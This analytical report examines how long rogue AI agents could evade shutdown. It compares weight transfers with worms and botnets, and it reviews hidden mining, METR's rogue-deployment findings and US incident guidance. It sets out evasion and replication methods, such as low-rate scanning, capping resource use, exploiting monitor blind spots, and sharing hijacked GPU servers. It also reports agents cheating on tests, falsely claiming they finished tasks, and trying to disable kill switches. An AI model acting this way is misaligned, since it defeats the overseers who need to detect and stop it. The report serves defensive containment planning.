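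The best consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Holding the compressed Kimi model would take at least 44 of the 32-gigabyte cards, and spreading it over home computers would make it very slow because data would have to cross the internet for every token. To run the best open-weight model, an agent therefore has to rent or hijack datacentre hardware, which usually involves a cloud company again.

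The models that fit on one card are much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Its more recent scores roughly fit this finding. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI gives it 144.9 points, slightly below the 147.3 it gives OpenAI's o3, which came out ten months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so the two models may be equally capable.

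A small model can already do some of what a rogue agent would need to do. Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines in Palisade's test, and its weights would take up only about 13.5 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter. The compressed model might perform worse, and a single graphics card would run fewer copies and hold less text in memory.

For now, a rogue agent can run a weak model almost anywhere but a strong one in relatively few places. Consumer graphics cards are so common that no provider could keep an agent away from all of them, but an agent using one would only have the abilities of last year's best models. If that one-year lag holds, a year from now such an agent could do much of what the best closed models of late 2026 can do.

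### How long provider dependence protects

Provider dependence gives the most protection against an agent that relies on one closed model and has prepared no alternative. The model company can cut off such an agent within minutes of identifying it. Finding all its accounts may take longer; Anthropic took ten days after detecting GTG-1002. Noticing the agent could take longer still, and until that happens, dependence on the provider does not stop it.

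If the same agent has a second provider ready, one company's ban delays it by perhaps a day. To stop it, the companies have to act together before it has an open-weight model running. After that, a ban makes the agent less capable but doesn't stop it. The agent may keep its harness, memory, money and stolen passwords when it changes models.

A self-hosted agent on rented servers still depends on a cloud company, which can shut off those servers as quickly as a model company can revoke a key. But the cloud company doesn't normally read what the agent writes. It may see only a customer who pays on time and runs a popular open-weight model, as thousands of others do. This could protect the agent for weeks or not at all, depending on how carefully the company checks new customers and how quickly it handles complaints.

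An agent running on hijacked machines has no account for anyone to close, so responders have to find each machine and persuade its owner or internet provider to act. If the agent copied itself as fast as Palisade's did and had a supply of suitable targets, it could spread to new machines faster than owners responded.

The lag also limits how long closed access protects against any given ability. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, one of them could match GPT-6.2 Astra's December result on AISI's hardened network around mid-2027. Defenders would have until then to prepare for agents that have that ability and don't depend on a model company.

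### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change, restrict or withdraw the model for every user at once. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Hugging Face could delete the page for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but people who had already downloaded the model could still run it without Moonshot's permission or a connection to the company. Sending the compressed version to somebody else takes a little over three hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

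The licence doesn't help much either. Moonshot could sue a company that broke its terms, but a rogue agent has no legal identity, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter it.

This permanence also helps defenders. No developer could interrupt Hugging Face's security team while it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack.

Before publishing a model, a developer can still limit its capabilities. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little lasting protection, because people with the weights can often remove that training easily. AISI didn't need to remove it from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied when the testers tried again.

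Moonshot went further and removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Metro Libre reports that, by Moonshot's own account, the published model solves 81% of the problems in a difficult hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The removal therefore lowered the score by only about a tenth, and people who have the weights can try to restore the lost ability with further training.

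## Conspicuous resource use, judged by worms, botnets and hidden mining software

When an agent runs on hijacked machines, no provider can close its account, so somebody has to notice what it is doing to those machines. Defenders have long experience of looking for unauthorised programs, such as worms, which copy themselves between machines without anyone's help, and programs that turn machines into a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by an attacker.

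### Slammer

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had fixed about six months earlier, though many owners hadn't installed the fix. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, according to CAIDA (2003), a research group that measures the internet.

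Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine sent this packet to random internet addresses about 4,000 times a second on average, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for each target to reply, and the number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes.

The code that chose the worm's random addresses also contained two errors, so many copies could never reach large parts of the internet. Other copies reached those parts, so the errors hardly slowed the worm as a whole, just as individual failures hardly slowed the group of agents at Hugging Face. The errors also made it harder for defenders to list the infected machines.

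The Slammer worm was extremely conspicuous. It jammed internet links, disabled cash machines and led to cancelled flights. Within an hour, many sites were blocking its packets, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. The blocking reduced the traffic but did not limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every machine it could in less than ten minutes.

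Much of the noise came from copies that kept searching after they had run out of targets. Moore and colleagues estimate that if the worm had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### How long it takes to send a model

A rogue agent that carries its own model has far more data to send. A model with 122 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up about 244 gigabytes, or 1,952 gigabits. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 33 minutes. The times in the table assume that nothing else uses the connection.

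| What is sent | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 32 millionths of a second |
| Text files that define an OpenClaw agent | 50 kilobytes | 0.4 thousandths of a second | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 122-billion-parameter model at 8 bits | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours |
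| 122-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 244 GB | 33 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| One-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 11 hours |

Sending the 244-gigabyte model once takes as much traffic as 600 million packets from the Slammer worm. At its peak, Slammer sent that many worldwide in about 11 seconds.

If every copy sent the model to one new machine at a time and there were no other delays, the number of copies could double every 33 minutes. That is far slower than Slammer but slightly faster than Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in a day. One copy would become about 1,000 after ten doublings, or five and a half hours.

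Failed attempts would slow this down. If each copy made one attempt an hour and a third of them succeeded, roughly the rate for Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's test, the number of copies would double every 2.4 hours and reach about 1,000 in a day. This assumes suitable targets never run out and nobody removes a copy. The size of the weights therefore rules out spreading within minutes, but it doesn't by itself give responders days to act.

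A large transfer can also reveal the agent. Sending 244 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second would use its full capacity for more than five hours, and other users would probably complain. At a company that trains models, transfers of that size may happen every day. If the model is open-weight, the new machine could download the weights from a public site, as any developer would, and the attacking machine would have little to send.

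The agent then has to get the model running. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental worm that sets up a model on each GPU machine it takes over and uses it to direct further copies. In 32 attempts on five machines, it completed the whole process 68.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% when it didn't have to run the model on the machine's own GPUs. The extra failures came mostly from installing missing software, configuring the model and connecting other copies to it.

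### Conficker and Emotet

Conficker, a Windows worm first detected in November 2008, spread more slowly than Slammer and lasted much longer. Microsoft had published a fix the month before, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. By 28 October 2009, more than 7 million internet addresses showed signs of infection, according to eWeek. The number of infected machines may have been considerably lower, because internet providers often change customers' addresses and one machine can appear under several.

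Each infected machine checked 250 new domain names a day for instructions. The attackers could send instructions by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block or register them all. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers did so, and directed the infected machines to its own servers. Two small mistakes in March let the attackers reach part of the botnet and install a version that tried 50,000 names a day. The group still cut most of the botnet off from the attackers.

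Cleaning the machines went much worse. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million were still infected after six years. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Countries with national centres for helping people clean their computers did no better than others. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without owners wasn't worth cleaning up.

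By then an infected machine did little except check for orders, so its owner had little reason to notice. A rogue agent could similarly leave inactive copies of itself, which would take up disk space but no GPU time. But these copies couldn't plan, earn money or react to defenders until somebody or something started the model. Conficker is therefore good evidence that responders would struggle to remove every leftover copy, but it provides little evidence of how long an active one could hide.

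Emotet was a botnet that spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected machines. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to servers under police control, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes. In April they removed the malware from those machines, but Emotet's operators later rebuilt the botnet.

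Almost ten months after the takedown, another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on machines it had already infected, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) reported that Emotet was sending malicious emails again by 15 November. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines between the return and early March 2022, compared with more than 1.6 million before the takedown. Most of that growth began only in January 2022. The police action therefore kept Emotet small for over a year but didn't end it.

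The police could disable Emotet all at once because its infected machines depended on a few hundred servers for orders. A copy of an agent that has its own model needs no orders. Air and colleagues warn that such a replicating agent would have "no single off switch". But Emotet came back because its operators were still free and had partners who could supply infected machines. If responders removed every copy of a rogue agent, it would return only if a person chose to rebuild it.

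### What a running model does to a machine

Conficker and Emotet needed very little of a computer's capacity, but a large model needs most of a powerful server. Its weights occupy GPU memory whenever it is loaded, even when it is generating no text. At 16 bits per parameter, the 122-billion-parameter model would need at least four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An Nvidia H100, which has that much memory, can draw up to 700 watts, so four of them under heavy load use about as much power as an electric kettle.

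If the owner needs the same memory, their programs will crash or fail to start, and somebody will probably investigate. An idle server is a safer place to hide, but its owner may switch it off to save money.

The cloud bill won't always reveal a rogue agent. Cloud companies usually charge for the time a server is rented, however heavily it is used, so the bill may not change if an agent takes over a server that is already running. It rises when the agent rents more servers on the owner's account, or when a system that automatically adds servers reacts to the extra load.

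| Sign | Hidden mining | Model on the hijacked machine | Harness that calls a model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor or GPU load | High nearly all the time | High while the agent is working | Low |
| GPU memory | Some, if it mines on GPUs | Most of it, all the time | None |
| Network traffic | Small and steady, to a mining pool | One very large transfer, then little | Small, to whoever runs the model |
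| Cloud bill | Rises if the intruder starts new servers | Rises if the intruder starts new servers | Hardly changes |

### Hidden mining

Software that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines is the closest older comparison to a rogue AI agent, because both would use those machines' processors heavily. Miners usually join a pool, which shares out the work and the earnings. Each machine has to stay in contact with the pool, so defenders can look for connections to known pools. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that its monitoring service caught a mining campaign in late 2025 by combining lists of malicious addresses with signs of unusual behaviour. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a July 2026 case in which intruders mined on a server that a company used to pass requests to AI models. The server repeatedly connected to a mining pool, but no single alert was enough to reveal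 the whole intrusion.

A rogue agent running its own model would have no reason to contact a mining pool, so defenders would lack one of their best clues. The ROME agents described earlier were easier to detect in this respect because they tried to mine cryptocurrency.

The most relevant mining campaign attacked machines built for AI. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes intruders who took over groups of servers through Ray, an open-source program that distributes AI work across many machines. Ray's developers intend it for closed networks, but many users leave it open to the internet. The intruders used Ray's scheduling functions to spread through each group of servers, and preferred those with Nvidia A100 chips.

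They also made their software less conspicuous by limiting it to about 60% of the available processors and giving it names that resembled ordinary system programs. On one system, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity although the miner was occupying 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. An administrator could have found the miner by also checking memory use.

Lumelsky and Elbaz discovered the campaign in early November 2025 and found evidence that it might have been active since September 2024, about 14 months earlier. An earlier campaign against the same weakness lasted from September 2023 to March 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). After the code-hosting site GitLab removed the intruders' account on 5 November, they moved to GitHub within days. GitHub removed their files on 17 November, and the intruders put up new ones the same day.

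These months are how long the campaigns lasted, and the intruders may have kept each machine for less time. They could continue a campaign after losing every machine they started with if they found new ones quickly enough. Oligo, which employs Lumelsky and Elbaz, also sells protection against such attacks. Still, the campaign is good evidence that GPU use alone doesn't expose an intruder, even when the chips rent for several dollars an hour.

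It is also relevant to how scarce suitable machines are. Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers on the open internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some are decoys, and many may have no GPUs or be hard to exploit. If 1% of them, or 2,300, could run a useful model and were open to attack, random guessing would find one about once in 1.9 million tries, because IPv4, the older and still most common type of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses.

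At Slammer's average rate of 4,000 tries a second, one machine would find such a server about every eight minutes, but the burst of traffic would be hard to miss. At one try a second, which might pass unnoticed, finding one would take about 22 days. An agent that looked up targets in an existing index of internet-connected machines, like the one that supplied the Ray count, could search faster and would be much less exposed than one that guessed at random.

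### How long intruders stay undetected

In the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025, intruders were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 days the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This is somewhat longer than the ten days Air and colleagues used to argue that detection would be slow.

The median covers very different attacks. Criminals who encrypt a company's files reveal themselves when they demand a ransom, which lowers the median. Intruders who want to remain hidden stay much longer, with a median of 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean workers who got IT jobs under false pretences. Some intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they may have no record of how the intruder got in.

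The difference matters for an agent that copies itself slowly. If each copy makes one attempt a day and succeeds 6% of the time, Qwen's lowest success rate in Palisade's tests, a copy that lasts 14 days makes fewer than one new copy on average, while one that lasts 122 days makes about seven.

But a rogue agent couldn't run a large model in the places where intruders hide best. Mandiant (2026) links the longer stays to devices at the edge of a network, which often lack standard monitoring. Routers and similar devices have little storage and no GPUs that could run such a model. An agent has to choose between a device that is hard to monitor but can hold at most a small harness and a GPU server that can run its model but that administrators are more likely to watch.

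Mandiant's figures also reflect how attentive the victims were. In 52% of cases the organisation found the first evidence of the intrusion itself, and in the rest it heard from someone else. Kutscher advises security teams to treat even minor malware alerts as urgent, because one group of criminals often breaks in and then passes the access to another. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. If an agent prepared its next move in a similar way, any alert after the first minor one might come too late.

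### Small harnesses and busy data centres

A model's size helps defenders only if each copy of the agent has to include the model. An OpenClaw agent's text files are slightly smaller than Nimda, a 60-kilobyte worm that Moore and colleagues use for comparison. The target machine would also need the agent framework, but that is ordinary software and doesn't require a GPU. An agent that spreads this way and calls a model running elsewhere could spread as fast as older malware and put a barely noticeable load on its hosts.

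To avoid depending on a model company, such an agent could hijack a few GPU servers and let many small copies share them, as the experimental worm was designed to do. At 40 agents per server, as in the cost example, 1,000 copies would need only 25 servers. But responders who found those servers could disable all 1,000 copies, much as the police did with Emotet. Black Lotus Labs found that Emotet's main control servers stayed active for 29 days on average after the botnet returned. GPU servers might not last as long, because each would be under heavy load and would receive requests from about 40 unrelated machines.

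Heavy load is a useful warning only where it is unusual. A home computer whose fans run all night will attract attention, as will a small company's only GPU server if it suddenly slows down. In a data centre built for AI, the chips are normally busy. Security Magazine reports that staff may not realise that a new job using 90% of the processors or GPUs for days is unauthorised, and may find out only when costs rise or capacity runs short. The operator of such a data centre couldn't find an agent by looking for busy GPUs, and would have to know who started each job and what it is for, and investigate any job that nobody can explain.

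## What evaluators, governments and critics conclude

AI developers run some of the data centres where heavy GPU use is least likely to reveal a rogue agent. In early 2026 METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could exploit this. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March.

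METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. The conclusion about robustness is close to the claim that rogue agents are self-limiting, but METR applied it only to agents inside the four companies at that time.

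### Why METR expected rogue deployments to be fragile

The motive METR had in mind for a rogue deployment was fairly mundane. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed the findings, gives the example of a Claude Opus 4.6 agent told to use GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer checked only its output, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent short of computing power might likewise start a rogue deployment to finish its task.

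METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of attempts. Developers describe similar behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 lists fabrication and dishonesty when caught among the model's main shortcomings relative to human staff.

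Agents had the opportunity because they often worked with all the permissions of the employee using them. David Rein, a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, found that an agent might get enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. One copy could serve many agents, as the server in the cost example did. But at Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

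Rein also found many weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, which the company fixed as he found them. He still expected somebody to discover a rogue agent within a few days, or weeks at most. The monitoring could easily miss any one action, but an agent would need to take many actions to achieve anything important.

Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each suspicious action, and staff respond immediately. An agent that takes 100 such actions a day has a 37% chance of lasting one day unnoticed and a 5% chance of lasting three. At ten actions a day, its chance of lasting a month is also 5%. At either pace, the agent averages about 100 actions before somebody catches it, so working slowly delays detection without increasing how much it can do.

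The calculation assumes that every action carries a separate risk of detection. If the monitor has a blind spot, an agent that stays inside it can take any number of actions without being caught. Rein's estimate therefore depends on agents failing to find such blind spots or to use them well.

METR found that the agents made obvious mistakes, some of which drew the monitors' attention, and that they chose poor strategies. Rein wrote descriptions of 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. An agent that guessed between a good and a bad strategy five times would have about a 3% chance of getting all five right.

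Yet the best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that take people 10 or 20 hours. METR attributes the difference to feedback. Agents do well when they can make many small attempts and see at once whether each one worked, and much worse when attempts are risky or the results unclear. Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as possible, and it earned nothing in any of four runs. An agent hiding from an investigation gets even less feedback than one running a business.

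METR's agreements with the companies may have softened the report. A company could withdraw from the exercise unannounced, and could redact private information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The estimate of days or weeks is based on narrower evidence than the rest, because Rein worked inside only one of the four companies.

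### Whether the judgement still holds

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they quadrupled between the end of the assessment and early December.

METR's later reviews of Anthropic's August risk report deal with different questions or rest on less evidence. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. That review concerns AI systems that do AI research, and an agent could be good at research without being able to survive a shutdown attempt. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes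 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, so it is weaker evidence than three weeks of tests inside the company.

Irregular's tests, described earlier, suggest that agents have become better at breaking into networks but hardly any better at evasion. If that holds for other models, METR's main reason for expecting a rogue agent to be discovered still applies, but the agent could do more in the days before that happens.

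### Self-replication in the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Air and colleagues report that both companies have made self-replication less important in their frameworks, although both still identify it as a key capability in loss-of-control scenarios.

Anthropic's framework originally required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version made this ability a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require ASL-3, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

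The change is easiest to defend for a closed model with well-guarded weights. Even a highly skilled agent can't copy weights it can't reach, so a company might reasonably focus on guarding them. But an agent can also set up someone else's model, as Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests, and guarding Claude's weights doesn't prevent that.

Self-replication also affects how long responders have to act. A company may still measure self-replication after it stops making releases depend on the results, but a sharp rise in the score, like the one from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, wouldn't automatically lead to faster monitoring or shutdown.

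### A fixable problem

Many people read the incidents of 2026 as ordinary security failures. Bloomberg's editors argue this in *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, published in Advisor Perspectives. They point out that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off the normal safeguards, set the agents' goal, supplied their tools and failed to constrain what followed. In a similar incident, one of Meta's models breached an outside service after someone mistakenly gave it internet access.

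The editors want the best models widely available for defensive work, with tighter controls on features that allow large attacks, such as unsupervised internet connections and access to credentials. They also favour outside audits, confidential reporting of serious incidents and clearer liability.

The record supports their account of the causes. Preventing the attack on Hugging Face would not have required a scientific breakthrough, and both companies have since changed their procedures.

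But a fixable problem may still recur. Similar mistakes occurred at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Irregular within months of each other, and all four had unusual expertise in AI or security. A rogue agent needs only one organisation that hasn't fixed its systems. The editors accept that agents find and exploit software flaws much faster than human hackers, so the same mistake now leaves defenders less time. Their proposed controls would also do little about an agent running its own open-weight model, because whoever runs the model decides whether it has internet access.

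### Larger swarms and AI monitors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, expects human oversight to weaken as companies automate their research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he notes that about 1,000 agents took part in the swarm behind the Hugging Face attack, and predicts that companies with automated research will have swarms hundreds of times larger. People would oversee these swarms much as a board of directors oversees a company, relying on the agents' own explanations. He puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

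METR's three investigators needed six days for the July investigation, even with AI agents doing much of the reading. If the work grew in proportion, a swarm 100 times larger would take the same team about 600 days to investigate, unless they handed more of the reading to AI.

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the same hearing that agents often do too much too quickly for people to supervise in detail, so companies already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to Wiblin, each company mostly uses its own models for this. A company can test a monitor by giving it made-up examples of forbidden behaviour and seeing whether it raises an alarm, but in May few companies did so at scale because they didn't yet think a model would cover for another copy of itself.

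Even if Kokotajlo's prediction is right, rogue agents might not escape control. A company can run more monitors as the number of agents grows, and it can stop a swarm without understanding everything the agents did. The prediction is more worrying if the company can't stop the agents without losing weeks of progress against a competitor, because they do most of its work. Staff might then ask for proof before acting, and that proof would have to come from other agents.

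### Aims, weights and attention

The two sides disagree about facts less often than they seem to. They mostly have different agents and different defenders in mind.

The July agents were pursuing a test score. Those who see the problem as fixable find this reassuring, because such agents have little reason to keep running after the test. But an agent pursuing a score can still seize computing power and mislead its graders, and METR's definition of a rogue deployment would cover it. The disagreement is about what happens after the task ends. If the agents stop, an unnoticed deployment ends on its own, and the window for containing it hardly matters. Agents given open-ended tasks, such as running a business indefinitely, might never reach that point.

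Access to weights determines whether a company can switch an agent off. METR's conclusion concerns agents on their developers' computers, while people who expect shutdown to become impractical are usually thinking of agents that have left those computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted identity checks as an obstacle. These checks make leaving harder, but they do not hinder an agent that hijacks servers and runs a published model on them.

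The third difference is the defender's attention. In explaining why a rogue deployment would fail, Wiblin assumes that the company cares about the problem and is alert to it. The agent would then have to avoid being exposed by cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and all its records would have to be consistent if anybody became suspicious. But inconsistent records would expose the agent only if somebody checked them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right agents and let them continue.

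Evaluators could collect evidence that might change either side's mind. They could leave agents running after their task is finished, with spare computing power within reach, and record whether the agents take it. They could also hide a harmless rogue deployment inside a company without telling the security team, and measure how long the team takes to find and stop it. Rein's figure of days or weeks is one expert's estimate, whereas a series of such drills would produce measured response times.

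### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents get out of control during training or testing. The document uses the term "super intelligence", but it also covers systems no more capable than people. A recent executive order told agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

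The agencies define a control incident as one where agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. Actions that result from an attacker's instructions don't count, so GTG-1002's use of Claude would not qualify. The definition covers agents that move machinery or money without permission as well as those that break into computers. They also define a near-miss, which would give companies a reason to record warnings, such as the messages on OpenAI's package server, before any outsider suffers harm.

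Much of the advice addresses weaknesses that the July agents exploited:

- Give agents only the access they need, and limit communication between them to intended channels.
- Watch especially for ways to copy weights or run a model unmonitored.
- Assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".
- Prepare ways to block or terminate agents quickly, and practise using them.

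National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the agencies' advice on responding to an incident. Companies should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents, then replace any credentials the agents obtained and rebuild compromised systems. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also avoid retraining a model in a way that rewards the behaviour or makes it harder to detect. This matters because OpenAI's research model had sometimes earned a reward for probing its surroundings.

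The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that a monitor failing or showing signs of tampering should lead to shutdown. This is a sensible rule for agents that can reach their monitors, as OpenAI's could on 19 July, because a disabled monitor may never send an alert. However, ordinary software faults will also interrupt expensive training runs under this rule.

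The guidance is mainly for operators. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), the co-founder of a security company objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The agencies do ask operators to notify affected organisations and share timelines with them, but operators can only do this after they discover the incident. Epoch AI and Hugging Face both had to defend themselves before the operator knew what its agents were doing. An agent that runs its own model on hijacked machines has no operator to follow the guidance.

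### The window these procedures assume

None of the ten practices that National Law Review lists has a deadline in hours or days. The steps suggest very different containment windows, as do the other procedures that companies and lawmakers have adopted or proposed since July. The table's last column gives rough estimates of how long each step would take.

| Procedure | What starts it | Time to act |
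|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown (US guidance) | A monitor flags a run or stops working | Seconds to minutes |
| Pause if staff can't rule out a problem (OpenAI) | A page to the people on call | About 30 minutes |
| Government shutdown order (proposed US law) | Officials learn of the incident | Hours to days |
| Checking facts, rebuilding systems and searching for similar agents (US guidance) | The first shutdown | Days to weeks |

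OpenAI's 30-minute limit is the clearest promise by a developer, but the clock starts when staff are paged, not when the agent takes its first unauthorised action. In July OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice the renewed attack and another five and a half hours to begin stopping it. With the alert at the same moment, the new limit would have cut the time to the first shutdowns by only about 2%. Most of the improvement would have to come from OpenAI's new monitoring, which is meant to raise the alarm sooner.

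A thirty-minute response would be fast enough to interrupt an agent like the one in Palisade's four-machine chain, which took about 54 minutes per copy, if staff were paged when the agent first broke in. If they were paged three hours later, the whole chain would already be running. Rein's few days would be adequate for an agent confined to its developer's computers, which is the situation he studied, but far too slow for one that could spread at Palisade's rate and had plenty of targets.

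The proposed AI Kill Switch Act assumes a longer window for intervention. The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident* reports that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model carries out a risky action its developer didn't intend. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Officials who learned of the incident from that announcement couldn't have stopped the attack, though they could have sped up the search for the last running checkpoint.

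The bill would also require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. That could speed up the response even if no official ordered a shutdown, because the company would have built and tested the switch in advance. Semafor warns that a model might disable the switch, hide its motives or copy itself elsewhere, and reports that models have already tried all three. The switch also wouldn't shut down a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's server.
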